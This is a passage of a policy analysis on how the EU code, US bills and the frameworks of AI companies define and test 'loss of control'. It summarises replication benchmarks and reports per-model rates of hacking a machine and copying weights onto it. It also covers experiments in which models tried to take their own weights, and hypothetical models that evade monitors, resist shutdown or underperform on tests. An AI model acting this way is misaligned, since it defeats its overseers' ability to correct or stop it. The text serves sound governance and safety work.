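Loss of control is one of four "specified systemic risks" in the code. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The definitions of these three all begin with risks from "enabling" something, such as an attack or the distortion of people's beliefs, and the first two also include lowering barriers for malicious actors. These definitions closely resemble the misuse threshold. The definition of loss of control includes neither "enabling" nor a malicious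 actor, so it applies as written even when nobody intends harm.

Providers that sign the code can't leave out loss of control, which is one of its four specified risks. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out two ways for a provider to identify systemic risks. For most risks, the provider lists candidates, analyzes their nature and sources, and decides which are systemic. It must always identify the four specified risks, without going through this procedure. It then has to develop scenarios for each one, evaluate the model, estimate the risk and decide whether the risk is acceptable. SB 53, by contrast, lets a developer choose its own thresholds, and some companies' voluntary policies have none for loss of control. Under the EU code, the provider has discretion at a later stage, when it writes and justifies its own criteria for an acceptable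 risk.

### Capabilities, propensities and affordances

The code has providers look for the sources of systemic risk in three places. Two of them, capabilities and propensities, are the two factors in the probability of harm from a model acting without a misuse actor. The third is affordances, meaning the access, tools and surroundings that people give a model. The appendix lists examples of each, including these:

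| Source | Examples relevant to loss of control |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Evading human oversight, replicating or improving itself, planning over long periods, knowing when someone is evaluating it |
| Propensities | Misalignment with human intent, "power-seeking", harmful resistance to goal modification, colluding with other AI models |
| Affordances and context | Access to tools, computing power or physical systems, the level of human oversight, weak security, poor explainability |

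Affordances can change the risk a great deal even if the model's capabilities and propensities stay the same. In an example with invented figures, a company's model tries to get around the company's controls ten times a year. If the model works in a closed environment without internet access, 0.01% of attempts might succeed, for 0.001 expected successes a year. If the company gives the same model an administrator's passwords, 5% might succeed, for 0.5 expected successes a year, which is 500 times as many.

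Some of the code's testing rules fit misuse better than loss of control. For example, evaluators must draw out a model's abilities at least as skillfully as the relevant misuse actors could, which doesn't help much when there are no such actors. Other rules apply to both risks. Evaluators must match the tools and software the model is likely to have in real use, and must try to minimize the chance that the model deceives them, for instance by deliberately underperforming on a test.

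Propensities also affect how much testing a provider has to do. A provider can reduce some of its work by showing that a new model is at least as safe as an older one that has been through the full process. To qualify, the new model must have equal or lower scores on capability tests and no known difference in propensities that the provider could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially. A model that was no more capable than its predecessor but noticeably more inclined to resist correction would therefore need its own assessment.

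The code also requires a provider to reassess its safety framework if it has reasonable grounds to think that something, such as a near miss involving its own model or a similar one, has materially undermined the framework. An escape that hurts nobody could therefore start a review under the code, but it may not be a reportable incident under the state laws.

### A system that never resists

The European definition and the American phrase "evading the control" both apply when a model copies itself to another server and keeps running. If people lose control through their own choices, only the European definition applies, because it describes a relationship between people and a model, while the American phrase describes something the model does.

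Suppose a rail company uses a model to plan its timetables, crews and maintenance. It works well, so over four years the company lets its human planners go, retires the old software and has the model rewrite the scheduling code. By then, no employee understands how the system chooses which trains to inspect. The model obeys every instruction and would shut down if told to, but the trains would then stop running. Because of an error in one cost figure, the model starts postponing brake inspections. Engineers notice that inspections are late and tell the model to fix the problem. It makes the changes they describe, but they are the wrong changes, and a train derails and kills 70 people.

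The staff could no longer reliably direct the system, because their instructions did not have the intended effects, and they could not modify it themselves. They could shut it down, but the consequences made that option close to useless. This fits the EU definition reasonably well. A provider might object that its own engineers could still have retrained the model, so humans had not lost the ability to direct or modify it. That objection is weaker if the engineers did not know what to change either.

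The evasion pathway is much harder to apply because the model did not get around anyone or anything. It did what it was told, which hardly counts as "evading" even on the broader reading. The autonomous-conduct pathway probably does not help either. Meaningful oversight may have been missing, but a human planner who postponed inspections by mistake would not be guilty of murder or assault. The 70 deaths are above the severity floor, yet the danger may never have been a catastrophic risk under the statutes.

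The developer might still have to report the derailment. Developers must report any loss of control that causes death or injury, and the state laws don't define the term, so a regulator could borrow the European meaning and apply it to the rail company's system. The developer would then have to report harm from a danger that the law didn't require its published framework to address.

One drawback of the EU definition is that dependence comes in degrees, and many organizations already rely on software that hardly anyone on their staff can repair. It is difficult to name the day the rail company lost control, whereas the day a model copied its weights would usually be in a log. Another is that the code's duties fall on the model's provider, which may know little about how many planners a customer has dismissed. The code partly addresses this by listing the level of human oversight among the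 sources of risk and requiring providers to monitor models after release.

### Proposals in Congress

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds that all the US bills it compares cover weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes committed with minimal human control, and that most also cover loss of control. The bills also set high thresholds for harm, ranging from more than 50 to 100 deaths and more than $1 billion in damage. The 2026 proposals differ mainly in whether harm must occur before the government is informed or can act.

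A discussion draft of a Great American AI Act appeared in June. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, its definition of catastrophic risk dropped the requirement that the harm arise from a single incident. This would make it easier to add up the losses when thousands of copies of a model fail separately. The draft also did not require actual harm for an event to count as a critical safety incident, but it left out deception by a model.

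A successor bill, the FRONTIER Act, restored deception. It was introduced on July 23 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In the July text, the whole entry for loss of control in the list of incidents is "Loss of control of such model," with no requirement of death, injury or damage (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, interprets this as covering any model that breaks out of its testing sandbox, the isolated environment where developers run risky tests.

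That would give regulators the early warnings that California's legislators removed from SB 53. But without a harm requirement, the definition of "loss of control" matters much more. A developer might run ten million automated tasks a year, and in one out of every 100,000 the model might take a few extra minutes to stop when told to. If each of these delays counted, the developer would file 100 reports a year, and a serious incident might be hard to spot among them. The European definition would exclude some of these delays, since a brief delay does not necessarily mean that people can't reliably shut the model down.

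Another July bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, directly addresses one of the three human abilities. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical capability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). A regulator could check for this capability before anything goes wrong, without deciding whether a model has "evaded" anyone. The requirement would not have helped the rail company, which had an off switch but could not accept the consequences of using it.

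### Anthropic's framework and draft bill

Anthropic's (2026) Advanced AI Framework, published in June, recommends that governments require developers to test for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development. It recommends a definition of catastrophic risk in line with SB 53's but does not define loss of control. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which introduces the framework, explains the category only by warning that systems that "act outside of their developers' control" could become harder to control, which is nearly circular.

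The framework treats automated research as a separate category that could amplify the other three. The EU code instead lists it as a capability that could be a source of risk, and includes the autonomous creation of AI models among the possible origins of loss of control. An advantage of the separate category is that a developer must assess automated research even if it is confident that people will stay in charge.

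The framework's list of incidents is close to the state laws', except that the unauthorized exfiltration of weights counts even if nobody gets hurt. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, as in the states. A model that copied itself to an outside server would therefore trigger a report, but one that stayed on its developer's servers and kept running for a week after people tried to shut it off would not, unless it also injured someone or deceived the developer. The copying may well be worse, because copies are hard to recall, but in both cases people fail to stop a model.

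In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays Politico's account. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent and threatened damages above $1 billion or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or "the model evading its developer's controls". An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in the June framework.

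This version looks narrower than the state laws in two ways. First, it mentions the developer but not the user, so it might exclude a model that defies the operator of a power grid while its developer could still step in. But the wording is Politico's, not the bill's, and Politico may have left out the user for brevity. The word "imminent" is the more serious restriction. The rail company's danger grew over four years and was not imminent until shortly before the derailment. An escaped model that is quietly acquiring money and computing power might also pose a grave danger that is not yet imminent.

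Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says the draft handles containment failures and automated research better than the FRONTIER Act did but is much weaker overall. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or to independent evaluators. The draft would also override SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois, so its wording on evasion would matter more than if it only added to state law. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the language on overriding state laws was not precise enough and that the company would revise it.

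### The bills of late 2026

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19. The announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), quotes Jacobs on models that break out of test environments and hack other companies, but it does not define loss of control. A discussion draft followed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the powers the draft would create with those in a revised FRONTIER Act, now sponsored by Trahan without Obernolte, and in Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. MONITOR would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, while the revised FRONTIER Act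 would set no binding federal safety standards.

Two parts of the SAFE draft cover harm without a human misuser and do not depend on the word "evading". The first would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Like the EU definition, this requirement concerns what people remain able to do. The second would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The derailment seems to fit, since nobody intended the model to postpone the inspections and the passengers were third parties. A developer would probably argue, though, that the rail company's own mistake caused the derailment.

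A regulator would still need a way to measure control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of another proposed federal framework, notes that metrics for loss of control do not yet exist and building them and the related testing methods will take years. This is a problem for every proposal here, and probably a bigger one for those that rely on evaluations before release than for those triggered by an incident. The SAFE draft's emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to begin.

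### Degrees of loss of control

Apollo Research, an organization that studies deceptive behavior in AI models, published *The Loss of Control Playbook* in 2025. It distinguishes three degrees of loss of control by how severe the harm is and how long it lasts. Deviation is the mildest. Bounded loss of control does serious damage, but people could in principle still contain it. Strict loss of control causes harm that is both very severe and permanent.

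The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, uses the term only for something near the top of this scale. It defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. A stolen copy doesn't meet this definition, because the thief still controls it. Most of the events that regulators might want to hear about wouldn't meet it either.

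The legal texts can be placed on Apollo's scale only roughly, because their authors did not write them with it in mind:

| Text | Harm required | Approximate place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| EU code, definition | None stated, though the risk must be systemic | All three degrees, apart from trivial deviations |
| State laws, evasion pathway | A risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Bounded and Strict |
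| State laws and Anthropic's framework, loss-of-control incidents | One death or injury | All three, but only the deviations that hurt someone |
| FRONTIER Act (July text), loss-of-control incidents | None | All three |
| Anthropic's draft bill, power to block a model | An imminent risk above the same floor as the state laws | Bounded and Strict, if the danger is close |

All of these texts address severity, but none requires the loss of control to persist. If a model evades its developer for one afternoon and does $2 billion of damage before engineers stop it, the event exceeds California's damage threshold, but it is not loss of control in the International AI Safety Report's sense, because people regained control. A model that nobody can remove from a million computers may have escaped for good, but if it has only slowed them down so far, a developer could argue that it poses no catastrophic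 risk until someone shows how it might do damage on the required scale.

The rail company's case is hard to classify before the derailment, because nothing has gone wrong yet. Apollo's playbook calls this a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems already have the means to cause a serious loss of control and only a trigger is missing. The trigger can be misalignment or a malfunction, such as the wrong cost figure. The playbook recommends working on the conditions that people can change now, namely where they deploy a model, what access they give it and what they permit it to do. These conditions overlap with the affordances in the EU code, and a company can limit them without first determining whether the model would try to escape.

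## Autonomy and self-exfiltration thresholds

Developers can also test whether a model could escape if it tried. An autonomy threshold is a capability level defined by what a model can do over long periods without human help, including acquiring resources and copying itself. These thresholds don't require a human misuser, so they seem to be the natural counterpart of the evasion pathway. Since 2023, however, Anthropic and OpenAI have both downgraded their replication thresholds, while models have become much better at the tasks involved.

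### The four stages of replication

Autonomous replication means that a model sets up working copies of itself and keeps them running without human help. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) breaks the task into four stages:

- **Obtaining the weights.** A closed model, whose developer keeps the weights private, would have to take them from the developer's systems.
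- **Obtaining computing power.** The model needs money to rent servers, or access to someone else's.
- **Running a copy.** The model installs the copy on the new hardware and starts it.
- **Persisting.** The copy keeps its access to the hardware even if people try to remove it.

Self-exfiltration covers only the first stage, in which a model copies its own weights out of its developer's systems without permission. A model can do this without replicating, because the copied weights do nothing until someone or something runs them. It can also replicate without exfiltrating itself. An open-weight model's weights are already public, and a model that manages a company's servers could start extra copies on those servers.

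### Anthropic's replication threshold

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, named misuse and "autonomy and replication" as the two sources of catastrophic risk. The company thought the second could lead to catastrophe "even if no one deliberately intends to misuse" the systems. It used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far above the minimum in the state laws.

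The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, each with stricter safeguards than the one below. A model could reach ASL-3 through either kind of risk. To reach it through autonomy, the model had to succeed at 50% of a set of tasks testing the basic abilities needed to gather resources and survive in the real world. Anthropic called this replication "in the lab". It acknowledged that the result was much less alarming than it might sound, because the tests assumed that nobody would step in to stop the model.

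Anthropic thought a model at this level would probably fail to get past even simple measures to stop it stealing its own weights, and would be unlikely to survive outside the company's systems. Although the threshold was written for harm without a human misuser, the extra security it led to at ASL-3 was mainly to stop human thieves, who might misuse the weights. There was also a small risk that a stolen model could survive and spread after later improvements.

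The threshold worked better as an early warning. Anthropic planned to test models after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that accounts for better methods. It aimed to set the tests so that a model would trigger them well before becoming dangerous, with a sixfold margin. It tentatively reserved ASL-4 for replication "in the real world", meaning that a model could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely unless people made a focused effort to stop it. That is much closer to the evasion pathway because it includes resisting people who are trying to regain control.

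Later versions moved away from this approach. In October 2024, version 2.0 made replication a "checkpoint" that did not in itself require ASL-3 safeguards, and in 2026 version 3.0 dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The current policy's row on sabotage covers some of the same danger, whether or not a model can copy itself.

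### OpenAI's research categories

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) separates tracked categories from research categories. The tracked categories are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has thresholds that can delay a release until safeguards are ready, and the highest threshold can halt development. Autonomous replication and adaptation is one of the research categories, for which OpenAI mainly commits to studying the danger and developing better tests.

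In the previous version, replication was part of a category called Model Autonomy. The 2025 update split that category and kept only its self-improvement part as a tracked category. OpenAI said the threat models (accounts of how an ability would lead to harm) were not yet mature enough for replication or for long-range autonomy, which means carrying out a long series of actions without human direction.

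OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", meaning that people could not cause the same outcome with tools like those available in 2021, before frontier AI. Its harm must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI does not specify which criteria replication failed. Replication probably meets the last two, since nobody had a model that could do it in 2021 and copies scattered across the internet would be hard to remove. It more likely failed for lack of a plausible route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

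OpenAI's own definition makes such a route harder to find. The model has to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm, all without using abilities from the tracked categories. A model that spread to a hundred servers and then attacked hospital computers would fall under cybersecurity instead. The definition leaves only models that do enormous damage without serious hacking or weapons, so it is unsurprising that OpenAI found this threat model immature. It covers harm whether the model acts on instructions or on its own initiative.

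The framework's entry for long-range autonomy also requires a report on safeguards against misalignment for any model with High or Critical ability in any tracked category. In the report, OpenAI could argue that the system's design gives the model no means of acting outside the system, or of persisting long enough to do harm. This argument concerns escape, but the reporting requirement does not depend on a replication test.

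In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework, most of which, as Constantin reported, dated from December 2023. Two events led to the decision, including one in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the aim as bringing monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. It does not mention replication or any plan to promote a research category. Two weeks later, OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity under the existing framework, linking to the 2025 update. Replication therefore appears to remain a research category.

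The practical changes that OpenAI announced in August may matter more than the category. The company now isolates risky research work more strictly from the internet and monitors all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as its earlier Sol model. If staff cannot rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of an alert, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, likewise starts with containing models in sandboxes during research. These measures make escape harder without first requiring evidence that a model can replicate.

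OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's compliance framework for California and the EU, still includes something close to a replication threshold. Its top tier for loss of control includes, as an example, a model that can acquire resources and expand its capacity "against active countermeasures". OpenAI describes the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, except for the risks related to self-improvement.

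### Tests of replication ability

RepliBench is the UK AI Security Institute's standard set of tests for the four stages. Its tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. According to Air and colleagues' summary of the original 2025 results, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks.

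The UK AI Security Institute has also tracked 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models were above 60%. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and were weaker at running copies on new hardware and keeping access to it.

RepliBench scores the tasks separately, so a model with a high average may still be unable to complete the whole process. If a model had a 60% chance of passing each of the four stages, and the stages were independent, it would complete all four about 13% of the time (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13). A model that could retry would do better, although each failure would give people a chance to notice. The institute cautions that its tasks are simplified and that success on them does not guarantee success in a real setting.

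Other researchers have tested more of the process at once. Air and colleagues describe an experiment by Pan and colleagues (2025) in which an open-weight Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, from the Chinese company Alibaba, replicated itself in 70% of trials when it already had access to the target machine. Another benchmark, *SOCK* (2025), defines levels of replication and persistence and scores models against them.

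The 2026 Palisade Research study by Air and colleagues tested hacking and copying together. The researchers instructed each model to break into a deliberately vulnerable machine and set up a working copy of a model there. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Weights it copied | Successful runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
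| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Its own | 0 of 25 | 0% |
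| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | 4 of 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 | 33% |

The Claude models improved at copying, while their success at hacking barely changed. Opus 4 took full control of the target machine in all 36 of its runs but produced only two working copies. Opus 4.6 took full control in 35 of 36 runs and produced 29 working copies. These results fit the institute's finding that the later stages were harder in 2025, and suggest that models have since become much better at them.

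Refusals greatly lower some of the rates. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, so it produced a working copy in only 15% of all runs. Opus 4.6 refused in 4 of 40. These figures measure how often a model goes along with a request to replicate, which may be a poor guide to whether it would try without one.

The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. Starting from one instruction, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then ended the experiment. Whether the number of copies would keep growing depends on how many attempts each copy gets before somebody removes it. At a success rate of 6%, a copy needs about 17 attempts on average to produce another, while at 81% it needs little more than one.

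These results probably overstate what the same models could do in the real world. The targets had a single, easy weakness and none of the usual defenses, and the models knew which machine to attack. Each target also had enough specialized hardware to run the copy. Air and colleagues think finding such machines would probably be the main obstacle to replication outside the test. But the study predates Astra, so today's best models would probably score higher.

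The study also did not test the first stage for closed models, which is whether they could get their own weights out. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen's. For the companies whose thresholds are at issue, the results therefore show only what a model might do after an escape.

### Evasion without escape

A model can evade control without replicating itself or leaving its developer's servers. It could disable the program that monitors it, or keep running after people tell it to stop. The plant model that falsely reports venting a tank could also fall within the evasion pathway, even if it would have failed every test in RepliBench.

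A model may need to do even less to evade a user, because customers usually control it only through their instructions and the permissions they give it. A model that secretly ignores those instructions has evaded the customer even though the developer still has full control of the weights.

OpenAI's framework addresses part of this danger under cybersecurity. Its description of the High level warns that a model able to work for long periods and bypass sandboxing or monitoring could weaken the company's ability to track and reduce every other risk. This matches the evasion pathway more closely than replication does, and it falls within a tracked category. It still wouldn't cover the false report about the tank, which takes no hacking skill.

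Replication has more to do with how long a loss of control lasts. A developer can usually stop a model that runs only on its own machines, by cutting the power if necessary. If copies are running on other people's machines, there is no single off switch, as Air and colleagues point out, and somebody has to find and disable every copy. The ability to replicate could therefore turn a serious but containable event into a permanent one, which Apollo Research's playbook calls Strict loss of control. The state laws, however, do not require the loss of control to be permanent.

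Evidence that a model cannot replicate itself shows that one of the worst outcomes is much less likely, but it does not rule out catastrophic risk through the evasion pathway.

### Ability without evasion

The ability to escape is not sufficient either, since a model that has it may never try. The UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication by the end of 2025, despite the large rise in success rates. The rate of attempts can also change without much change in ability. Air and colleagues cite a controlled experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) in which Claude 3 Opus tried to take its own weights. It tried in 35–80% of trials after researchers trained it on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% in the control condition.

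Some models copy themselves without explicit instructions. More than half of the models in Zhang, Yu and colleagues' *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tried to do so when they were under operational pressure and had access to a cluster of servers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a similar test, with triggers such as heavy demand on a service. But starting extra copies on servers an operator has provided can be a sensible way to handle heavy traffic, and it becomes evasion only if the model gets around a limit someone has set.

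Copying on instruction is not necessarily evasion either. The models in Palisade's study followed the researchers' instructions. If a criminal gave an open-weight model the same instructions, the model would be obeying its user, and the developer would have already given up most of its control by publishing the weights. The autonomous-conduct pathway would fit better if the copies then carried out cyberattacks without meaningful oversight. The evasion pathway might apply later, if the criminal tried to call the copies back and they resisted.

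Finally, an escaped copy may do no harm. A copy that sits on a rented server and answers trivia questions has evaded its developer, but it has not killed anyone or destroyed any property. The legal definition concerns the risk of harm above the floor, which adds a third factor to the earlier formula for a model acting without a misuse actor:

chance of catastrophe = (chance that the model tries to escape) × (chance that it succeeds if it tries) × (chance of harm above the floor if it escapes)

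An autonomy threshold measures only a model's ability to escape, not its chance of trying or the chance that an escape causes catastrophic harm. In a hypothetical case, a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of trying to escape, and an escape has a 5% chance of causing harm above the floor for catastrophe. If the model's chance of success rises from 6% to 81%, the annual chance of catastrophe rises from 3 in a million to about 40 in a million. If the chance of success instead stays at 6% and the chance of trying rises to 1 in 10, the annual chance rises to 300 in a million.

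### The incident clause on exfiltrated weights

The state laws' incident clause on model weights, which requires death or bodily injury, can cover a model that exfiltrates its own weights. What counts as "unauthorized" is less clear. For example, a model given an administrator's password for routine maintenance might use it to send its weights to an outside server. The developer could argue that it had authorized the access, but the clause covers access and exfiltration separately, so permission to open a file need not include permission to send it elsewhere.

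Some forms of escape would not involve exfiltration. If a model starts an unauthorized copy on another of its developer's servers, the weights have not left the company, although the access may still be unauthorized. A model might also train a smaller model to imitate it, known as distillation, which Air and colleagues mention as one way a rogue model could reduce the hardware it needs. The smaller model would have different weights, so the developer could argue that nothing had been taken. Regulators would then have to treat the event either as deception or as a loss of control, which also requires death or injury.

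Requiring actual harm, as the California committee wanted, makes more sense for a malfunction than for exfiltration. Exfiltration rarely hurts anyone when it happens, because the danger lies in what the copy does next. The requirement is easier to defend as a way to filter out trivial events, such as an employee opening the wrong folder, but lawmakers could have done that by requiring only that the weights leave the developer's systems. Anthropic's June framework takes this approach.

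The requirement also depends on information that the developer may not have, because a developer cannot easily see what a copy running on someone else's hardware is doing. If a copy escapes in March and injures someone in November, the escape becomes reportable as a weights incident only in November, and the developer will know to report it only if somebody connects the injury to the copy.

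## Thresholds for automated AI research

In October 2024, Anthropic downgraded its replication threshold to a checkpoint and added an AI research threshold, defined by how far a model can automate or speed up AI research and development. Anthropic was concerned that such a model could bring rapid, unpredictable advances that outpaced the company's ability to evaluate them. In 2025, OpenAI similarly kept self-improvement as a tracked category and moved replication to its research list.

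A model can cross one of these thresholds just by being very good at the AI research its developer gives it, even if it never leaves the developer's servers or disobeys anyone.

### Anthropic's two tests

The last row of the table in Anthropic's policy covers AI systems that can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams. It applies to fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now Anthropic evaluates only AI research, the field that probably suits current models best and is easier to assess. Faster AI research could also make all the other threats in the table develop very quickly.

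Either of two conditions is enough to meet the threshold. One is that models could fully replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. If those employees cost $1 billion a year (an invented figure), models that did all their work would count at $4 billion but not at $6 billion. Models that could do only 95% of the work would not meet this condition, however little they cost.

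The other condition is "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to observe or expect a doubling in the rate at which AI's overall capabilities improve. The baseline is the faster of two rates: the one Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible, though it need not be proven, that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff, computing power or general productivity, so that the trend would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

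### The doubling arithmetic

Anthropic explains "double the rate of progress" with an example. In a baseline year, developers use three times as much computing power as the year before, and better algorithms get three times as much out of each unit of it. The two gains multiply:

3 × 3 = 9

Doubled progress means fitting two such years into one. Because the second year's gains build on the first year's, they also multiply:

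9 × 9 = 81

So the threshold corresponds to an 81-fold gain in a year, and not to the 18-fold gain one would get by doubling nine.

This test is hard to meet if automation mainly improves algorithms. AI researchers can't quickly build new chip factories, so computing power might still grow only threefold. If so, algorithms have to supply the remaining 81 ÷ 3 = 27, which is 3 × 3 × 3, or three years of algorithmic progress in one. Automation would therefore have to triple the speed of algorithmic progress to double the overall speed.

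It also takes more than doubling researchers' productivity, as the policy notes. Suppose that twice the research effort makes algorithms improve only 1.4 times as fast, because good ideas get harder to find. The year's gain is then 3 × 3^1.4, or about 14, and overall progress is only 1.2 times as fast as normal. Anthropic's February 2026 wording did not clearly distinguish the two kinds of doubling, and the company clarified in April that it meant progress in capabilities.

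A July revision also excluded cases in which AI only offsets a slowdown. For example, a chip shortage might have cut the yearly gain from ninefold to threefold if AI research tools had not kept it at ninefold. AI would then have doubled the speed of progress compared with what it would otherwise have been, but progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic does not count this, reasoning that the slowdown and the speedup might continue to cancel out. That is a reasonable way to identify runaway growth, but if the shortage suddenly ended, the same tools might push progress past the threshold with little warning. Anthropic intends the threshold to mark the start of dramatic "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones still. The company concedes that the threshold has been hard to put into practice.

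### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's levels

OpenAI has two self-improvement levels. The April version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also has two, one for acceleration and one for automation. Their security levels follow a scale from the research organization RAND for protecting model weights, on which level 4 is meant to stop thieves with the resources of a state.

| Level | Test | Main consequences |
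|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated R&D | Replacement of all research scientists and engineers, or doubled progress plausibly due to automation | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, alignment assessments, outside review of risk reports |
| OpenAI, High | Same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
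| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI progress substantially faster than historical rates because of the model's use | Security level 3, plus a safety case before release or high-risk internal use |
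| Google DeepMind, automation | Full automation of the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | Security level 4, plus the same safety case |

OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example of a generation. At the Critical pace, that step would take four weeks. Anthropic's illustrative baseline is a ninefold gain per year, so a twofold speedup would produce an 81-fold yearly gain, and a fivefold speedup would produce a gain of 9^5, or about 59,000-fold.

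A forum post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that this is much too late. If "several months" means six, progress at five times the 2024 speed would amount to 2.5 years of progress at the 2024 rate before the test is met, which the post rounds up to about three. At twice the 2024 speed, it would amount to only one year. The post also objects that OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement or describe how to recognize a superhuman research scientist. The High level comes earlier, but it requires only better security.

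Google DeepMind's acceleration level has no numerical threshold. It concerns what a model "has been used" to do, so the company can apply it only after the speedup has begun. The company can apply the automation level in advance, but "any team" is ambiguous. It could mean that one automated team is enough, or that the model must be able to replace whichever team one picks. Google DeepMind may judge both levels partly by its own research progress, because it doesn't expect other groups to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. This is sensible, but outsiders can't see most of that evidence. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, criticizes the framework more generally for relying on internal judgment.

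Only OpenAI's Critical level automatically halts development. Google DeepMind requires a safety case for deployment, but not for further development. Anthropic commits to delaying its work in two cases. The first is when it has a clear lead over every competitor but can't make a strong argument that the risk is contained. The second is when its competitors can all make such an argument and its safeguards lag behind theirs.

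### No misuser and no specified harm

A misuse threshold specifies an actor, resources, a comparison and a harm. The research thresholds keep only the comparison, which is between AI progress with and without automation. The people using the model are the developer's own staff doing their jobs.

Anthropic's row mentions threats to international security only to describe the fields it covers, and neither of its two conditions requires anyone to be in danger. OpenAI pairs each level with a "risk of severe harm". For High, the listed risk is only that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate. For Critical, it is that new capabilities and risks, including risks to human control of the AI system itself, could emerge faster than the company's oversight can handle. Google DeepMind treats research ability as a "cross-cutting risk factor" that could lead to severe harm through misuse, misalignment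 or wider structural changes.

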